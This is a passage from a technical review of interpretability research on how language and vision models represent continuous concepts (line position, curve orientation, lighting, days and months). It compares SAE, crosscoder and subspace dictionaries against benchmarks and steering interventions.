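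The dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million features, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of these features cover the curve in overlapping ranges. For example, one fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widen towards the end of the line. At most character counts, only two or three of the ten are active. Decoding these ten features alone gives a curve close to the original, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

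In this real case, tiling is sparser than capture because it needs two or three latents per token instead of about six. Restricted R² with six atoms would leave out four of the ten tiles, so it would probably make this dictionary look poor.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, which is relevant to Michaud and colleagues' concern that larger dictionaries might keep dividing a manifold more finely. One possible reason is noise. Even 150 separate probes, one for each count, had a typical error of five characters, so features with ranges much narrower than that would gain little. Some features did split in another way. Three cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at all line widths, another fires more on long lines and the third fires more near the line's end.

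Two tests support the claim that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace that contains the curve substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Within that subspace, replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

### Line positions in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the experiment with publicly available models and SAEs. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives results for the three models with an SAE comparison, each at the layer where a linear probe worked best.

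| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the linear probe | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Variance in three principal components | 97.1% | 93.9% | 78.8% |
| Curve in the span of the SAE features | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Less similar |

Three components explain more of the variance in Llama than six do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models, layers and data all differ between the two studies, the data because T-Tech used only one line width. A benchmark should therefore measure the embedding dimension on its own prompts instead of assuming it is six, as in the earlier study.

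The strongest SAE features again have hill-shaped responses, and the peaks of the top 20 in each model cover almost the full range of positions. To compare the SAE with the model, T-Tech projected the mean activations onto the span of the selected atoms. The projections closely match the original activations. This is unlikely to be chance, since 20 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would capture only about 0.5% of the variance. But the test uses the atoms and ignores the latents, so it shows that the SAE has directions for the curve, not that its code reconstructs the curve. Gurnee and colleagues ran a stricter test by decoding the features, but neither group reports an R² for its comparison.

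T-Tech also measured the angle of each point in the plane of the first two principal components. In Llama, the angle had a period of about 155, close to the line width of 150, so it covered 0.97 of a turn over the whole range of positions. This steady rotation is weak evidence for a clock-like code, because PCA often bends a smoothly changing sequence into an arch, which by itself can sweep up to three quarters of a turn. Wrapping the same documents at 75 characters would test whether the period follows the line width.

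### Curve orientation in InceptionV1

The orientation of a curve in an image is a better test of continuity because it can take any value. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. Cammarata and colleagues described these curve detectors in 2020, and Gorton later used an SAE to find more of them.

Fel and colleagues compared neurons, SAE atoms and a Grassmannian block on synthetic curves whose orientation turns through a full circle. Each neuron covers a narrow wedge of angles, with gaps between them. The SAE atoms fill most of the gaps, but each atom still covers only one wedge. A single block stays active at every angle, and its output forms a closed loop.

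They gave the block 16 dimensions to see how many it would use. Because the angle repeats after 360 degrees, the output can be split into Fourier harmonics. The first goes round once per full turn of the curve, the second twice and the third three times. The table compares the harmonics in the network's response with those in the block's output.

| Harmonic | Network response | Block output | Null: first harmonic plus noise |
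|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% |

The first three harmonics account for 89% of the variance in the block's output (59%, 18% and 12%). The second harmonic stays the same when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees, which may explain why some neurons in the network respond at both angles.

A Fourier transform can split any signal into harmonics, so finding some power in the second and third isn't enough. Fel and colleagues ran a matched null test to rule out an artefact:

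1. Keep only the first harmonic of the network's response.
2. Replace everything else with random noise that has the same total variance.
3. Pass the result through the same trained block and repeat the Fourier analysis.

The noise spread over hundreds of harmonics, so the second and third had only 0.04% each. The real values were 470 and 314 times as large. Without the noise, the output contained only the first harmonic, because the block is active at every angle and so acts as a fixed linear map, which cannot create new harmonics. These results rule out the block and random noise as the source of the second and third harmonics.

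They don't establish how much of the pattern comes from the images. A pixel's brightness changes abruptly as a sharp curve sweeps across it, and an abrupt change contains many harmonics. Running the same analysis on the raw pixels or on an untrained copy of InceptionV1 would show how much the trained network adds.

The table also gives an upper bound on how much of the shape the block recovers. A Grassmannian block only projects and rescales the activation, so it can't hold more of the first harmonic than the network's response contains. The first harmonic makes up 43.6% of the response and 58.9% of the block's output. Before rescaling, the block can therefore hold at most 43.6/58.9, or 74%, of the variance that depends on the angle. It covers all angles but misses at least a quarter of this variance.

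A benchmark that treated orientation as a plain circle would underestimate how many dimensions the shape needs. If each harmonic divides its variance equally between sine and cosine, two dimensions can hold only 59% of the block's output, three can hold 68%, and eight can hold 96%. The stable rank would be about 3.4, again far below the number of dimensions the shape needs.

### Lighting in rendered scenes

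Fel and colleagues also tested lighting in DINOv3. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, and moved the sun around each one at several heights. Then they ranked the blocks of a Grassmannian dictionary by how closely each block's output followed the lighting across all twelve models.

One block tracks how much sunlight reaches the object, and another tracks how much of the image is in shadow. The norm of the first block follows the true brightness as the sun moves around the object, at every height tested. Both blocks respond on all twelve models, which is good evidence that they represent lighting rather than a particular object.

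The evidence for recovered geometry is weaker. Fel and colleagues show the match in plots without a fit score, and they chose the blocks using the same renders they plot. Choosing the blocks on six objects and testing them on the other six would be more convincing. The main comparison also uses the block's norm, a single number that one SAE latent could in principle track just as well. They argue that an SAE would need separate directions for different regions and intensities, but they don't report running one on these images.

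The block follows brightness, a single quantity that depends on both angles of the sun. Those two angles describe a dome, so an experimenter might have expected a dome-shaped feature in DINOv3 and scored the block as a failure, even though it may accurately describe what the network represents.

### Known coordinates, unknown shape

An experimenter who controls an input knows its coordinates but still has to measure the shape that a network gives them. A circle of input angles can become a loop through eight dimensions, and a linear character count can become a twisted curve. For each case, the table separates the known coordinates from the measured shape.

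| Variable | Known exactly | Estimated from the network | Dictionary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | The number | Periods, size of each circle, dimensions | None in the helix studies |
| Line position | Characters since the last break | Curve and dimensions | Ten features tile the curve |
| Curve orientation | Angle | Share of each harmonic | One block covers all angles |
| Lighting | Direction and height of the sun | Which function of the two the network represents | One block follows brightness |

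Because the coordinates are known, one can test position directly by fitting a readout from the matched block or group to the coordinate with a whole range of values left out, then measuring the error on that range. Leaving out single values makes the test too easy when the steps are small. In the InceptionV1 test, for example, the 1,800 angles are 0.2 degrees apart, so every omitted angle has almost identical neighbours.

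The reconstruction target has to come from the activations. A reasonable choice is the average activation at each value, taken over inputs that differ in everything else, such as curves with different thicknesses or lines with different words. An R² against this target measures how well the dictionary agrees with the network's average response. It doesn't test whether a helix or any other formula is the right description, so that needs a separate comparison with other shapes.

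## Testing a recovered shape by intervening on the model

A dictionary can reproduce a network's activations accurately and still describe a shape that the network never uses. GPT-2, for example, has a circle of weekdays but fails at weekday arithmetic. Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal, in a post for Goodfire, point out that the geometry of a model's activations need not match the geometry of its behaviour. Moving along a shape could change the output in messy, unrelated ways. To test whether the model uses a shape, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

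### How an intervention works

1. Choose a prompt whose answer depends on the concept, and a layer and token where the model seems to represent it.
2. Run the model up to that layer and record the activation h.
3. Replace h with a changed activation h′ and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the output probabilities with those of the unchanged run.
5. Repeat with control changes of the same size.

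To move along a curve s from the prompt's own position v to a new position u, Gupta and colleagues use

h′ = h + s(u) − s(v)

This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever it encodes about the other words in the sentence. The same formula works for a block. To turn June into September, one subtracts the block's decoded output for June and adds its output for September.

Each control tests a different alternative explanation.

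| Control | What it would mean if the control had the same effect |
|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Any change of that size would do |
| Change of the same length from another block | Any learned direction would do |
| Straight line between the same two endpoints | The path between the endpoints doesn't matter |

Swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about September is also a useful check. If even that doesn't change the answer, later layers aren't reading the month at that token, and the experiment can't test the shape.

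### Removing and adding a SASA block

Dalili and Mahdavi ran interventions with SASA in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. For months and for weekdays, they picked the eight-dimensional block whose norm best separated the names from other tokens. Each prompt states a sentence, then repeats it up to the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the activation at the first name and measured the total probability of all seven weekday names as the next token, or of all twelve month names in the month prompts.

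The removal test deleted the part of the activation that lies in the span of the block's atoms. The addition test replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added a fixed vector multiplied by a strength α. This vector was the average of the block's decoded outputs over all the names, in four sentence templates that the test didn't use.

| Intervention | Probability of a month name | Probability of a weekday name |
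|---|---|---|
| **Removal:** none | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Selected block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Next-best block for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| **Addition:** none | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Selected block, α = 1 | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Selected block, α = 2 | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Next-best block, α = 2 | 7.2% | 11.3% |
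| Block for the other concept, α = 2 | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Random vector, α = 2 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The controls are convincing. Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed component had almost no effect. Even in sentences written for weekdays, the month vector raised the probability of a month name from 0.6% to 56.8%. The next-best block ranks second at detecting the names, but removing it changes very little, so a block can detect the names well without the model relying on it.

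About half of the original probability remains after the removal. Some of it may come from other blocks, and some from the sentence itself, since a month is a natural continuation of "The festival is held in".

These results show that the concept is present in the block's subspace, but not that the block recovered the cyclic order. The score adds up all twelve months, so a model that answered "March" after a sentence about June would score as well as one that answered "June". The addition test can't detect order either, because averaging over the names cancels their evenly spaced positions on the ring and keeps only what they share. A block that held the months in a scrambled order, or all at the same point, could pass both tests.

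Swapping June's output for September's and measuring how much the prediction shifts between those two names would test the effect of position. Engels and colleagues did something similar with a plane from clustered SAE atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi report that moving around the rings of days and months in Mistral changes the predicted names, but those rings come from the raw activations rather than from a SASA block. They leave it to future work to find meaningful coordinates inside a block.

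### MAXBENCH: sampling from a representation

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, test a whole representation at once by drawing random points from it. The benchmark, released in September 2026, covers ten methods, six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. Collect sentences that end in a word for the concept, and record the activation just before that word. Hold out some of the words.
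2. Fit a representation to the activations, or select one from an existing dictionary.
3. Draw random points s from the representation.
4. While the model answers an unrelated instruction, replace its activation h with (1 − α)h + αs. The strength α shrinks as the answer gets longer.
5. Have another language model judge the answers.

Exclusivity measures whether the answers clearly express the concept. Completeness uses entropy to measure how evenly they cover the concept's members and categories. Two other scores measure fluency and how well the answers follow the instruction. All four run from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.

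Five of the methods fit an affine subspace, which is a flat subspace shifted from the origin by an offset, here the average activation for the concept. The table shows results for Gemma-3-1B, averaged over the concepts.

| Representation | Exclusivity | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE atoms | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| One component of a mixture of factor analyzers | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
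| Affine subspaces | 1.50–1.64 | 1.49–1.55 | 1.54–1.59 |
| Random directions around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The random directions have the right offset but no recovered geometry, yet they did almost as well as the mixture component. Setting the offset to zero also consistently lowered the affine methods' scores. In the three other models, random directions did much worse, so the choice of directions matters more there.

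The low SAE score is weak evidence about whether SAEs capture the geometry. The SAE atoms had an offset of zero, which put them at a disadvantage. The selection rule also disfavors tiling, because it ranks latents by their correlation with the whole concept. If half of the examples are about days, a latent that fires on every Tuesday and nothing else has a correlation of only 0.28. The benchmark also allows at most four atoms for days, so it can't include a separate atom for each day of the week.

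The affine methods have another advantage because they learn from sentences about the concept, while the SAEs and mixtures learn from general text. The test also keeps only one of the mixture's 9,000 components, although Shafran and colleagues found that broad concepts span several.

The days are the natural place to compare flat subspaces with curves. The table gives overall scores for the three larger models.

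| Representation of days | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE atoms | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| One mixture component | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Affine subspaces | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Spline through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The spline is clearly the best method only in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, prompting beats every other method. That matters for controlling a model, but it doesn't count against a claim about geometry, because prompting doesn't recover any geometry.

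Neither exclusivity nor completeness depends on order, which is the bigger limitation for judging geometry. If Tuesday and Friday traded places on the curve, random samples would still produce days, and all seven about equally often. The benchmark can show that a region of activation space belongs to a concept, but not whether that region is a ring or a shapeless cloud.

### Steering along a fitted curve

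*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes a method that involves order. Its experiments use layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with similar tasks for months, letters and ages.

1. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and average those with the same correct answer.
2. Fit a cubic spline that passes exactly through the averages. For days and months, the angle of each average in the first two components sets its place on the curve, so the order comes from the activations. For letters and ages, the researchers supply the order.
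3. Move from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.
4. Insert the activation at each step and average the output probabilities over 16 prompts.

Along the curve, the probability passed through the intermediate values in order. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any single value of the concept.

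The researchers then fitted a second curve to the model's normal output distributions and measured how far the steered outputs deviated from it. The distance between two distributions p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when they are identical. They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The R² values in the table measure how closely these activations follow the original activation curve, compared with a straight line.

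| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal outputs, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Distance from normal outputs, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R² of the activations found by the search | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R² of a straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is more informative than the forward test because its target is a sequence of outputs rather than the activation curve. In the forward test, much of the orderly behaviour follows from how the curve is constructed. If the curve passes exactly through the average for Tuesday, the model will naturally answer "Tuesday" there. A spline fitted through Monday, Friday and Tuesday, in that order, would probably make the model give those answers in the same order.

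Straight segments through the same averages would be a better control than one long straight line, because they keep the intermediate points and remove only the curvature. The two kinds of steering in the study also replace different parts of the activation, so the path may not explain the whole difference in their results.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compare distances along the two curves and get a correlation of 0.999 for both letters and ages. A high correlation is not strong evidence of a precise match, because it is hard to avoid when both curves visit the same values in the same supplied order. For example, if each curve visited 24 letters with step lengths that varied independently between 0.5 and 1.5, the distances along the two curves would still have a correlation of about 0.98.

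In their video experiment, they trained a network to predict frames of a car climbing out of a valley, and again found a correlation of 0.99. But they calculated the "output" distribution over positions from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position, so it isn't an independent measure of behaviour. The predicted frames are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination.

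One experiment on surfaces used a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words that Llama learns from a long random walk in the prompt. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row and left the column nearly unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. A dictionary said to recover a sphere or a torus should pass a similar test, with each coordinate changing the output separately.

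### Testing order and continuity in a dictionary

Nobody has yet run a full test of this kind on a block or a group of SAE latents. To avoid the circularity, one could fit a curve to the block's outputs with Wednesday left out, move the activation to the point halfway between Tuesday and Thursday, and check whether the model outputs "Wednesday". A curve fitted with the days in shuffled order should fail this test. The splines with missing days in MAXBENCH come close to this, but their overall score doesn't show which day appeared at which position. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test on held-out numbers is a better precedent.

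Testing continuity requires a stricter check that equal steps along the shape produce roughly equal changes in the output. The intervention should come early in the network, because the staircase that Gupta and colleagues found at layer 2 largely disappears at layer 28.

A prompt that forces the model to name a day could also make a continuous representation look discrete. Gupta and colleagues report that the seven weekday names receive 74% of the next-token probability in the arithmetic questions, compared with 2% in their ordinary sentences. It is safer to read out something that can vary gradually, such as a predicted hour or age.

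### When geometry and behaviour disagree

The whole-activation swap is the first thing to check when a block has a high R² but moving along it has no effect. If the swap also fails, the layer or token is probably wrong, but if it works, the model is getting the information from another part of the activation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* gives a plausible example, since Llama has a ring of months but answers calendar questions with circles for ordinary addition. In such a case, the dictionary may have recovered the ring correctly even though the model doesn't calculate with it.

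The opposite case, a strong effect with a poor geometric score, has two common explanations. The intervention may depend only on what all the values share, as with SASA's averaged vector or the random directions in MAXBENCH. Or the dictionary may tile the shape, in which case seven weekday atoms could steer a model to any day and still have a low restricted R². Replacing one value with another, such as Monday with Thursday, separates these explanations because a shared vector can't make that change.

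R² can also be high when a block misses directions that account for little variance but are important, such as those that encode the last digit on the number helix. If that block is used to change 37 into 52, the model could get the tens digit right and the units digit wrong. A benchmark should therefore score the intervention separately for each part of the concept that the model has to get right.
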